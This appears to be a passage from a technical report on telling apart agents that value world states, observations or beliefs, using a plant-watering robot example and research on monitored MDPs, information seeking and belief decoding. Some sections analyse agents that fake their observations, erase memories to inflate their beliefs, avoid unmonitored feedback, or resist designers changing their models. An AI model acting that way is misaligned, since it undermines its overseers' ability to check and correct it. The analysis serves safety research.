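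A third simulation used an agent that looked only one step ahead. Jarrett and van der Schaar deliberately interpreted it as a perfect planner, and the method translated the agent's uneven thresholds for reaching a diagnosis into uneven penalties for error. They present such results as a description of what the agent effectively prioritises, without claiming that it actually computes these priorities. All the behaviour was simulated, and the method had to be given each test's accuracy and risk.

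The method narrows the range of possible rewards for the plant robot. Suppose that, without a filter and with even odds that the soil is wet or dry, the robot gives up 0.08 in reward to use the probe. If it chose optimally, wet soil must be worth at least 0.36 to it. We could infer a minimum of only 0.22 from its watering alone.

But the same purchase also fits a reward of at least 0.45 for a green image. Inverse active sensing attaches the penalty for error to the true condition θ, so it assumes that the agent cares about the truth. A doctor who cared only that the patient's chart looked right would order the same tests if only the tests could make the chart look right. To distinguish the two motives, the observer has to include this chart-based reward among the candidate hypotheses and then watch a case where the chart can be faked.

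In later work on inverse decision modelling, Jarrett and colleagues separate how an agent turns observations into beliefs from how it turns beliefs into actions. In their example, a planner maximises expected reward minus three penalties on information processing. The weights on these penalties describe traits such as how flexible the planner's decisions are and how much surprise it tolerates. An agent may therefore also skip a useful test because the penalty for revising its beliefs is too large, even if it cares about the answer.

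### When seeing the reward takes effort

The probe tells the robot about the soil. An agent that is still learning may instead need to find out whether it did well, and this too can take effort. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this with a second process, the monitor, that controls when the agent sees its reward. The agent maximises

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)

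Here rᴱ is the reward from the environment and rᴹ is the reward from the monitor, often a penalty for asking to see rᴱ. The agent always sees rᴹ, but it sees only a report of rᴱ, which may be wrong or missing. The total includes rᴱ even when the report is missing.

Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while the owner is away, it gets no bad feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable. They want an agent that does not try to escape bad rewards by avoiding the owner or breaking the home's sensors. In this report's terms, the robot should have a world-state reward and treat the feedback as evidence about it.

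Whether a learner behaves this way depends on how it treats a missing reward. In a small grid, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, stepping on a bad cell carried a penalty of 10, and asking to see the reward carried a penalty of 0.2. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero walked over the bad cells without asking, and asked only on the step to the goal. An agent that skipped its updates when the reward was missing learned to ask at every step. A third agent estimated the missing rewards from those it had seen and learned the best policy, which avoids the bad cells and never asks.

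The first agent appears to avoid bad news, but it had the same task as the others and differed only in its learning rule. The third agent stopped seeking information because it no longer needed it, so someone who began observing it after that would never see it check anything.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, repeated the comparison with neural networks and a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 each time it asked to see its reward. The network that estimated missing rewards soon stopped asking, while the one that counted them as zero asked all the time. The network that skipped updates asked mainly when it watered, so an observer might easily have thought it the most careful of the three.

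They then let the robot see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered the plants on both sides about equally well, which shows that an agent can keep doing its task where it gets no feedback. But when they added cacti to the unmonitored half, the robot watered those about as often as the plants, although each watering carried a penalty of 1. It had never seen that penalty and wrongly treated the cacti like the plants. Harm that occurs only where nobody gives feedback can therefore come from ignorance as well as from a goal about feedback.

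As one remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling made the robot more cautious by training 500 reward estimators and having it plan for the worst of ten drawn at random. In a version where the robot had seen the penalty for watering cacti, it watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before and watered ordinary plants slightly more.

The opposite problem is that an agent may have to accept a loss of reward to learn anything. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to press a button that reduces its reward to turn on monitoring before it can learn the best policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent tries new actions cautiously because some may never yield a visible reward. Both behaviours are part of learning, and they are weak evidence of whether the agent will end up with a goal about the world or about its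 feedback.

### Checks with other causes

Training often adds an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for visiting rare states or seeing something hard to predict. If the plant robot still values a probe reading at 0.05 after training, it will give up as much as 0.05 in other reward to get one, even if it values green images and has the filter. An observer could wrongly conclude that it wants the reading to guide its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning made the reverse mistake in Heaven/Hell, where it took consulting the priest, a useful check, for a goal.

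The experimenter can watch what the robot does after a reading. A robot that values wet soil will water the soil if the probe shows dry and do nothing if it shows wet, whereas a robot that merely likes readings will fit the filter after a dry one. The experimenter can also offer a reading that couldn't change the robot's action. If the robot still gives something up to get it, the robot values the reading for something other than help in getting wet soil or green images.

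Checking can also be a habit. If the robot always read the probe first in training, it may keep doing so without using the result to plan. To test this, the experimenter can tell the robot that the soil is dry, make sure it believes this, and then offer the probe with a small penalty for using it. A robot that reads the probe only to plan would have no reason to accept the penalty, because it already has the information.

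A habit can also stop an agent from looking at useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer et al. (2026) placed complete task solutions where language-model agents would find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email, the help text described a command that returns the complete solution. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this text in 97.5 per cent of runs but called the command in only 0.5 per cent.

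The solution would have helped an agent that wanted to complete the task as well as one that wanted only to pass the tests, so ignoring it is not evidence for either goal. Some agents may have regarded using it as cheating. But Engländer and colleagues also found that agents given a special tool for editing files were less likely to open a solution they had found. More reasoning made them more likely to open one, raising gpt-oss-120b's rate of doing so on Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 per cent. An editing tool seems unlikely to change what an agent wants, so routine probably explains at least part of the failure to look. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

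The third cause is a grader who likes to see checks. If the plant's owner gives a higher score whenever the log shows a probe reading, the robot may learn to read the probe just to raise its score. The experimenter can test for this by hiding some readings from the owner, but the robot must believe they are hidden. If the robot stops checking in those runs, it was probably checking for the owner.

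### Do language models check before they act?

The benchmark in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests whether language models choose to check for safety problems before acting. Four models had the job of deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could inspect a safety report first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned 0. The scenarios varied the penalty for inspecting, the severity of the possible problem and its probability (10, 40 or 70 per cent).

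A value-of-information calculation shows when a model that maximizes only expected points should inspect. Let p be the probability of a problem and c the number of points deducted for inspecting, and assume that every problem would cause a failure and that the inspection would find it. Skipping the inspection yields an expected 100(1 − p) − 150p points. Inspecting, and cancelling if there is a problem, yields 100(1 − p) − c. The model should therefore inspect if 150p is greater than c. The deductions given as numbers were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, so the model should inspect at the lower two when p is 10 per cent and at all four when p is 70 per cent.

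The models responded much less to probability than this. Raising the probability from 10 to 70 per cent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, although nearly all the models' explanations referred to expected value. Severity had a far larger effect. The last column below comes from a separate test on 50 selected scenarios, in which every model always inspected when the check was free and created no obligations.

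| Model | Inspects, all scenarios | Inspects, negligible severity | Inspects at a price of 60, selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | 33% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 18% |

Opus 4.8 inspected more often than the points alone can explain, even when little was at stake. It might care about safety apart from its effect on the points, or training might have made inspection its default.

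Tafveez also tested whether models avoid a fact because knowing it would oblige them to act, as behavioural economists have found that people sometimes do. In sharing games, for example, some people use uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. The models showed little sign of this motive. When inspection was free but finding a problem would oblige the model to fix it, with possible delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate fell from 100 to 40 per cent. When o3 still had to fix any problem it found but faced no threat of cancellation, the rate was 86 per cent, so the threat to the payoff mattered more than the duty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected every time in all these conditions.

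These results do not show whether the models aimed to deploy safely or to score points, because an undetected problem could lose a model points as well as harm people. The models were in the same position as the plant robot without a filter. Another version of the experiment could separate the two goals by letting the model secure the 100 points whatever the report contained, for example by filling in the launch record itself. It would then measure whether the model still paid to read the report and cancelled when it found a serious problem.

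## Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs

As the previous section noted, a robot that gives something up for a reading it cannot act on must value that reading for some other reason. It may care about what it believes, which is the third hypothesis about its goal. To test this, the experimenter can shut off the tap and lock the lens while the soil is equally likely to be wet or dry, then offer the robot a soil probe reading at a small penalty.

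### The ρ-POMDP

Araya-López and colleagues call a POMDP with a belief-dependent reward a ρ-POMDP. It keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of the ordinary model but replaces R(s, a) with a function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action. With n steps left, the best expected total is

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. An ordinary POMDP follows the same formula, with ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

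The model suits tasks such as surveillance and exploration. A robot searching for a hidden object can work out where the object is by checking every other place, without ever seeing it. A reward on the current state and action cannot identify that moment, because nothing in the room changes when the robot reaches its conclusion. Including the whole history in the state would solve this, but the number of states would grow enormously. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of active localization, in which a robot tries to become sure of its own position and has no destination to reach.

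One objection to belief-dependent rewards is that information is always a means to something else, so a well-defined problem should define its reward on states. Araya-López and colleagues reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use because they do not yet know what the agent will find or how to respond. This justifies the model as a design tool, but finding out whether a trained agent values information for its own sake requires a test.

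### Why a linear belief reward adds nothing

The first section mentioned that a ρ-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP exactly when its reward is linear in the belief. The proof is short. Let eₛ be the belief that assigns probability 1 to state s. Every belief is a weighted sum of these, b = Σₛ b(s) eₛ, so a linear ρ satisfies

ρ(b) = Σₛ b(s) ρ(eₛ)

Setting R(s) = ρ(eₛ) makes this the expected value of a world-state reward. If the beliefs are correct, every policy has the same expected return under ρ as under R, so behaviour cannot distinguish the two. A history reward could match a world-state reward exactly for the same reason.

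Belief-dependent rewards are a distinct hypothesis only when they are not linear in the belief, since only then do they differ from the expected value of every world-state reward. To match a belief-dependent reward ρ, a world-state reward would have to equal ρ(eₛ) in each state s, where eₛ is the belief of an agent certain that the state is s. For example, let b be the probability the robot assigns to the soil being wet. The rewards b² and √b are both 0 when the robot is sure the soil is dry and 1 when it is sure the soil is wet. The only world-state reward that agrees with them in both cases is 1 for wet soil and 0 for dry soil, and its expected value is b. When the robot is unsure, b² is less than b and √b is greater.

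### News that cannot help

The curvature shows in how the robot treats useless news. Before it takes a reading x, its average belief afterwards must equal its belief now:

Σₓ P(x) bₓ = b

With the probe and even odds, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the reward is linear in the belief, its average also stays the same, so the news adds no expected reward. Yotam and Indelman (2023) derive the same result for longer plans in *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees*, showing that if the agent fixes its actions in advance, the expected state reward at each step does not depend on what it will observe.

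Spreading the belief out raises the average reward if the reward is convex (curving upwards, like b²) and lowers it if the reward is concave (like √b). The table gives the expected reward with no new observation, with one more camera image and with a probe reading, starting from even odds.

| Reward | No news | Camera image | Probe reading | What the robot would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
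| b² | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.5 | Up to 0.25 to read the probe |
| √b | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.5 | Up to 0.21 to avoid reading it |

The last two rewards need a different set-up, because a robot that won't accept a penalty to get a reading may have no use for the reading rather than be avoiding it. To detect avoidance, the experimenter should let the probe report automatically and penalize the robot for switching it off.

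The experimenter learns little from a single choice if the robot makes mistakes. With a price of 0.1 and the Boltzmann constant of 5 used earlier, a robot with the b² reward buys the reading with probability 0.68, and a robot with the linear reward does so by mistake with probability 0.38. A robot with the √b reward switches the probe off with probability 0.63, compared with 0.38 for the linear reward. Each choice is less than twice as likely with the curved reward as with the linear one, so the experimenter would have to repeat the offer.

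An observation reward can make an agent act as if it valued information. A robot that values green images would give up as much as 0.5 in reward for another image at even odds, because the image is green half the time, regardless of what the robot learns from it. The experimenter can tell whether a robot values green images or information by using a broken camera that shows green half the time whatever the soil is like. The robot that values green images would still give up 0.5 for such an image, while the robot with the b² reward would give up nothing.

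Having to make a report can also make otherwise useless information useful. Suppose the robot must finally state whether the soil is wet and earns 1 for a correct answer. Its expected reward is the larger of b and 1 − b, which is convex, and a probe reading raises it from 0.5 to 1. Yet the reward depends only on the soil and on the robot's last action, the report. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* notes more generally that an ordinary model with linear rewards can represent any belief-dependent reward that is piecewise linear and convex. The test therefore works only if the robot knows it has no report left to make.

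The same robot may also want information in one situation and avoid it in another. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* describes an agent that monitors a museum and earns a reward whenever it is sufficiently sure where a visitor is. Suppose the plant robot similarly earns 1 whenever it is more than 80 per cent sure of the soil's condition, whatever that condition is. At even odds it earns nothing, and using either the camera or the probe would raise its reward to 1. If it already believes with probability 0.9 that the soil is wet, it earns 1, and another camera image can only lower its reward. With probability 0.18 the image is brown, which would return the robot to even odds and no reward. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.18 to avoid the image, but it would not mind the probe, which always leaves it certain. An experimenter who offered the robot only a camera image,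 and only when it was already confident, would conclude that it disliked information.

### Planning with a curved reward

The shape of a belief-dependent reward affects how hard it is to plan for. In an ordinary POMDP, each plan's expected reward is a linear function of the belief. For the plant robot with one action left and no filter, doing nothing is worth b and watering is worth 0.8, so the best value is the higher of two lines. With more states the lines become planes, but for any fixed number of steps the best value is still the maximum of finitely many of them. A planner can store those planes instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

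Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex at every horizon, provided that the planner starts from a convex value function, such as zero. If ρ is also piecewise linear, the standard exact methods work with small changes, but each update produces more planes because it has to combine the pieces of ρ with those of the future values.

The planner has to approximate a smooth convex reward ρ. It draws tangents to ρ at chosen beliefs and uses the highest tangent at each point. For b², the tangents at 0, 0.5 and 1 are the lines 0, b − 0.25 and 2b − 1, and the error is at most 0.0625. With tangents every 0.1, it is at most 0.0025. These errors add up over time, but discounting limits the total error in the value to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the maximum error in the reward. For ε = 0.0025 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.025. The bound also holds for negative entropy,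 a common measure of certainty, even though its slope becomes infinite as the agent approaches certainty.

The tangent method does not work for √b or for rewards that favour uncertainty, because a tangent to a concave function lies above the function. Fehr and co-authors (2018) covered rewards that may curve either way but must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in belief. They showed that the optimal value function over a finite number of steps is then Lipschitz-continuous too. The value at one belief therefore bounds the values at nearby beliefs from above and below, and a planner can tighten these bounds where needed. The reward √b fails this condition near 0, where its slope grows without limit, and the museum reward fails it because it jumps.

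*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* avoids both conditions by simulating possible futures. One of its algorithms calculates each belief exactly and needs only a bounded reward, so it can handle the jump. Another takes less computation and estimates beliefs from samples, but its proof of convergence requires a continuous reward. Such planners could let an agent learn some facts about a patient while remaining uncertain about confidential ones. These results don't show that networks learn belief-dependent rewards, but difficulty in planning for such rewards is not a good reason to rule them out.

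### Curiosity as a reward

*Active inference*, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, gives agents a belief-dependent reward from the start. The agent chooses actions that minimise *expected free energy*, which combines how badly the agent expects to do with how little it expects to learn. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, show how this fits the ρ-POMDP. Their agent makes some number of observations and then commits to a final action. An observation with cost c has expected free energy

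G = c − I(b) + the expected G of the best next action

and a final action has a G equal to minus its expected reward. I(b) is the expected information gain,

I(b) = H(b) − Σₒ P(o) H(b′), with H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) ln b(s)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. Minimising G without discounting gives the same policy as solving a ρ-POMDP that adds a bonus of I(b) for each observation to the ordinary rewards. The intermediate entropies cancel, so the total expected bonus is the starting entropy minus the expected entropy when the agent commits, and it is largest when the agent ends up certain. Unlike b², this bonus is the same whether the robot becomes sure the soil is wet or dry.

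When the plant robot's belief is at even odds, a probe reading reduces the entropy of that belief by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the bonus still applies when there is nothing left to do, the robot would give up as much as 0.69 in reward for a reading it cannot use.

Cooper and Velasquez argue that the bonus needs no tuning, because the theory measures reward and information in the same unit and so fixes the bonus's weight at 1. But their experiments use each task's reward numbers without deriving them from the theory, so the weight is fixed only relative to a scale that the designer chose. Multiplying every reward and cost in the plant example by 10, for instance, would not change what an ordinary planner does, but it would make the same bonus a tenth as large relative to the rewards.

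The bonus did help in several tests. In one, an agent could inspect four options before choosing one. With the bonus it chose the best option 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for a planner that looked equally far ahead without the bonus, and its average reward was higher too. On an 8 × 8 grid with a hidden target, the success rate was 66.5 per cent with the bonus and 2.5 per cent without it. The planners looked only two steps ahead in both tests, so the bonus probably made up for their short lookahead. In Tiger, where they looked six steps ahead, both succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time. Across 100 randomly generated problems with two states, a weight of 1 came close to the best possible weight in 9 per cent of cases with one step of lookahead and in 32 per cent with three.

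These results suggest one way an agent could accidentally acquire a goal that depends on its beliefs. If the agent cannot plan far ahead, a preference for gaining information may earn it more of an ordinary reward than careful calculation would. That preference could then persist after training, like the exploration bonus in the previous section.

Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, drop the fixed weight and estimate it from an animal's choices. The animal repeatedly chooses between two options that give the same reward with different, unknown probabilities. The model scores each option by

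U = E[reward] + c · E[information]

and the animal is more likely to choose the option with the higher score. The weight c is its curiosity, which can change from trial to trial and can be negative. The model also assumes that the animal expects the probabilities to drift, so it becomes less sure about an option that it has not tried for a while.

They first simulated agents with different motives. The table shows which option each agent came to prefer in two versions of the task. Each version is named for how often its options gave a reward.

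| Simulated agent | Options of 0% and 50% | Options of 50% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward, no curiosity | 50% | 100% |
| Very curious, no interest in reward | 50% | 50% |
| Strongly negative curiosity | Whichever it settled on early | Whichever it settled on early |

The 50 per cent option is always the less predictable one. In the first version it also gives more reward, so an observer could not tell whether an agent chose it out of curiosity or for the reward. In the second version the two motives lead to different choices. The agents with negative curiosity split almost evenly, with 505 of 1,000 runs settling on the left option in the first version and 489 in the second.

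Konaka and Naoki then built a method that uses an animal's record of choices to infer its estimates of the probabilities, its confidence in them and its curiosity over time. When they applied it to rats, the estimated curiosity was negative, meaning the rats tended to stick with the option they were more certain about. Their curiosity rose when the environment was uncertain and they could expect to learn more from it.

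This is weaker evidence than a useless-information test would give, because what a rat learns on one trial can help it on the next. The score counts only the coming trial's reward, so a rat that planned further ahead could appear curious even if it wanted only reward. Negative curiosity is harder to explain by planning ahead, which gives a rat a reason to learn more. But a habit of repeating the last choice would look much the same as negative curiosity, and an experimenter would have to rule it out before concluding that the rats disliked information.

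### Hope, dread and chosen beliefs

Economists have proposed belief-dependent rewards for people as well. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know it. For example, someone waiting for a medical result may feel hope or dread, depending on what they believe the result will be. If these feelings are not linear in the probability of good news, the person has a reason to seek the result early or to put it off, even if knowing it would not affect any decision.

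Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose a robot enjoys believing today that the soil will be wet tomorrow, but values the wet soil itself at only 0.1. Today it wants to plan to water tomorrow. By tomorrow the enjoyment is over, and the 0.2 penalty for watering exceeds the 0.1 value of wet soil, so the robot leaves the plant dry. If it can foresee this, it cannot enjoy expecting wet soil. An observer using the inference methods described earlier would have trouble with this robot because those methods assume that the agent keeps pursuing one reward.

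Another of Caplin's models, summarised on his page *Anticipatory Utility*, concerns people who are afraid to be tested for AIDS, and includes a policy designed to encourage testing and slow the spread of the disease. The test can guide treatment, so refusing it means giving up useful information. The plant robot would also refuse useful information if its dread were strong enough. At even odds, the probe is worth 0.1 to a robot that values wet soil and can still water. If the robot's reward also includes √b, where b is its belief just after the reading, looking lowers that term by 0.21 on average. This outweighs the 0.1 gain, so the robot will not look.

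Economists call this *information avoidance*, the subject of a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein. Refusing a test does not prove that someone has a belief-dependent reward, because the person may be worried about something in the world, such as an employer or partner learning the result. An experiment to check the belief hypothesis would have to keep the result private and give the person no way to act on it.

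People might also adjust their beliefs directly. In a 1982 model by Akerlof and Dickens, people have preferences about what they believe and choose their beliefs accordingly. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) weigh the pleasure of optimism against the worse decisions it leads to. In the plant example, some optimism would not worsen the robot's decision. After a brown image, the correct belief in wet soil is 0.1, but watering is the better choice at any belief below 0.8. A robot that raised its belief to 0.7 would get more reward from that belief and still water the plant. At 0.85, it would not water the plant, even though the soil is probably dry. An observer who saw only whether the robot watered the plant could not detect the optimism at 0.7.

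### Scoring beliefs instead of images

A designer might still want to reward beliefs, because a robot that understands what a filter does to its camera images cannot change its belief about the soil by fitting one. Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal from the second section and examine it as a solution to input tampering. The reward function receives the agent's belief about the state instead of the camera image, and the agent uses the images only to keep that belief accurate.

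The agent might then tamper with its beliefs. Suppose the plant robot has seen a brown image and can fit the filter, erase its memory of doing so and take three more images, which all come out green. Having forgotten the filter, the robot would treat them as ordinary evidence, and its belief that the soil is wet would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.99. If the reward is the robot's final belief that the soil is wet, this plan earns about 0.89 after the penalty for the filter, while watering earns 0.8.

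To prevent this, the agent can judge future outcomes with its current *predictive model*, the part that turns actions and observations into beliefs. The current model includes the filter, so it gives wet soil a probability of 0.1 no matter how many green images follow, and the plan earns no reward. The same idea protected the reward function in the second section.

The agent's current model and a later one can still disagree. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models might store the same belief differently, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If a reward function reads the first number as the probability of wet soil and retraining swaps the order, the reward now favours dry soil. What the agent does about this depends on how it predicts its own future actions:

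- If it expects a later model to choose those actions, it may have a reason to stop anyone from changing its current model, including a designer who wants to improve it.
- If it plans as though its current model will choose every later action, and does not treat later models as evidence about the world, it has no reason to influence them.

Both results assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second design removes the incentive to tamper, but it also needs a reward function that interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could seek beliefs that the reward function misreads, much as it might have sought misleading images. Everitt and colleagues argue that a stable model makes correct interpretation possible in principle, but they leave open whether training can make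 beliefs transparent enough in practice.

The privacy assumption may be hard to maintain for a capable agent. If its beliefs are stored in the memory of an ordinary computer, other programs can read them and people can act on the results. The agent's beliefs would then affect the world other than through its chosen actions, and the proof would no longer apply.

An agent whose beliefs are perfectly protected can still be poorly informed. A robot with the √b reward would refuse the probe even while keeping its model accurate and its memory intact. The designer could create this problem by accident. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, so that the agent has a reason to make its success visible. But if "clear" means a belief above 0.8, the robot has a reason to stop looking once its belief passes 0.8, as in the museum example. A reward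 linear in the belief does not create this incentive.

The belief must also include the fact the designer cares about. Training a model only to predict future observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some future observation might depend on it. In the gridworld, the agent can later remove the fake diamonds it tapes over its view, so tracking the real diamonds helps its model predict future observations. If the plant robot had a permanent filter and no probe, as in an earlier example, its model could stop representing the soil, and a reward function based on the robot's belief about wetness would have nothing to score.

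## Whether the agent represents the hidden state

If the plant robot's model stopped representing the soil, the robot could water dry soil and leave wet soil alone only by luck. An observer who suspects that the robot values wet soil might therefore look inside the robot for information about the soil. This assumes that an agent pursuing a hidden fact must carry information about it that its current observation lacks, and that its choices must depend on that information.

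Suppose the robot receives its first image, someone fits the filter in front of it, and the robot then chooses whether to water. The current image is green whether the soil is wet or dry. A robot that values wet soil should still water if the first image was brown and do nothing if it was green. Since the current image is the same in both cases, the robot can choose correctly only if something inside it differs between them.

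That difference need not be a belief about the soil. A record that the first image was brown would be enough, as would a table listing an action for every history. Such a table would soon be too big, so a network of limited size has to compress the history, for example into a belief.

The first premise fails when the same action is best whatever the hidden fact is. If the penalty for watering were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the robot would do best to water every time, and it could value wet soil without knowing whether the soil was wet. Even with the 0.2 penalty, a robot that always waters loses only 0.05 on average, so training might not push it to remember the first image. An agent can also store information outside itself. For example, the robot could leave the watering can beside a dry plant and later act on seeing it there.

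The second premise matters because a network may carry information that it never uses. To find out whether the robot uses its memory of the soil, an observer has to change that memory and watch what the robot does.

### Tracking the soil to predict the image

A robot that values green images may need the same information. Let b be the probability it assigns to the soil being wet. Without a filter, doing nothing produces a green image with probability 0.1 + 0.8b. The robot needs only this number to judge whether to water, but we can calculate b from it. A method that reads b from the robot's internal activity would therefore work equally well whether the robot values wet soil or green images.

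More generally, an agent needs only a summary of its history that predicts the reward from each course of action. For a robot that values green images, that summary can leave out the soil if the filter is permanent, but not if the filter will come off before the robot takes an image it cares about.

The robot must represent the soil to adjust to it, but representing the soil is not enough to show that the robot has a goal about it. An observer would learn more from finding no such representation, provided that the robot needed the information and that the search was good enough to detect a representation if there was one.

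### Decoding beliefs from memory

To search for a representation, researchers record a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs, and train a small model to predict the hidden fact from them. They call the small model a probe, but "decoder" avoids confusion with the soil probe. A decoder can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so it needs controls:

- A second decoder receives only the current observation. If it does as well, the first one has not shown that the network remembers anything.
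- The same decoder learns from an untrained network, or from shuffled labels. Its accuracy there shows how much comes from the decoder itself or from chance.
- The researchers vary the decoder's size, because a large decoder might work out the fact for itself from inputs that the network merely passes along.
- The test includes cases where the fact and its usual signs disagree, such as dry soil behind a green filter.

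In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to estimate the value of each action. They then estimated the mutual information between the memory and the correct belief, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

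In one task, a signal at the start of a corridor of length 50 shows the agent which way to turn at the far end to find a treasure. No network with less than 5 bits of information about the belief reached the maximum return, and the best networks had about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67. The correlation between information and return was 0.82, and 0.53 in a corridor twice as long. But only one of those bits concerns the treasure, and the rest concern the agent's position. The total therefore does not show that a network remembers the signal, and turning the right way at the far end is better evidence that it does.

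In a second task, the agent was on a mountain, observed only a noisy measurement of its altitude, and received its true altitude as a reward. The networks' memories again came to carry information about the agent's position. Because the measurement errors average zero, using the measurement as the reward would not have changed any policy's average reward. An agent that cared only about the measurement would therefore have had just as much reason to work out its position.

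Lambrechts and colleagues also added hidden variables that had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. As training went on, the memory held less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. A decoder could still find the irrelevant variables in the memory, even though the network had no use for them. With four of them in the corridor task, the memory still held more bits about them than about the relevant state, because they varied so much.

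Other researchers found similar representations in other settings. As Lambrechts and colleagues recount, Mikulik and co-authors (2020) trained recurrent networks on tasks that changed from episode to episode, and could closely map the networks' memories to the summary of history that an optimal agent would use, and map that summary back to the memories. Wijmans and co-authors (2023) decoded maps from the memories of blind navigation agents. Shai and co-authors (2024) studied transformers, the networks behind language models. They trained transformers only to predict the output of a hidden process, and found the geometry of beliefs about that process in the activations. This last result fits the argument about the two robots, since predicting observations was enough to produce a representation of the process that generated them.

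### Maps in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model was shown a full grid with walls as text and had to reach a goal square. The researchers used decoders to try to recover what was in each square from the model's activations at a few positions after the grid.

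On 11 × 11 grids, a small nonlinear decoder identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent at best, while a linear decoder identified only 39.1 per cent. The decoded maps marked several neighbouring squares as the goal or as the agent's position, but the most likely square for each was on average less than two steps from the true one. After the model had reasoned about its move, the decoder's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the model's next move became easier to decode.

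Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's wrong moves were right on the map decoded from it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which they take as a sign that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the four moves often shorten the path, so some mistakes would be right on the decoded map by chance. Also, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, which suggests that the model had information the decoder missed.

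The researchers controlled for the decoder's own ability to solve the maze when they decoded the model's planned moves. They made the decoder output all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a sensible route from its own earlier guesses. It predicted the first move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, against 25 per cent for guessing. A decoder with four layers predicted the first move less accurately than one with two. If the decoder were solving the maze itself, the larger one should have done better.

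None of this shows that the model uses the decoded map. To test that, researchers can edit the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Arghal and colleagues cite Li and co-authors (2023), who used this method on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They found that the network had developed a representation of the board and that this representation affected its predictions.

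In GPT-OSS-20B, the edits were less successful. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model's choice stayed the same all 144 times.

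Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, so the success with all layers is weak evidence that the model uses its map. The single-layer failures do not prove that the model ignores its map, because the information may be spread over many layers. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open.

Arghal and colleagues' main grids also could not separate observation-based goals from world-state goals, because the model saw the whole grid. They tried a version where fog hid every square the agent had not yet come close to, but GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, made the same mistakes except for hitting walls. They give no success rates for these trials, and newer models may do better. When a model plays this badly, it is hard to tell whether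 it fails to track the hidden squares or tracks them but fails to use that information.

### What competent agents must have learned

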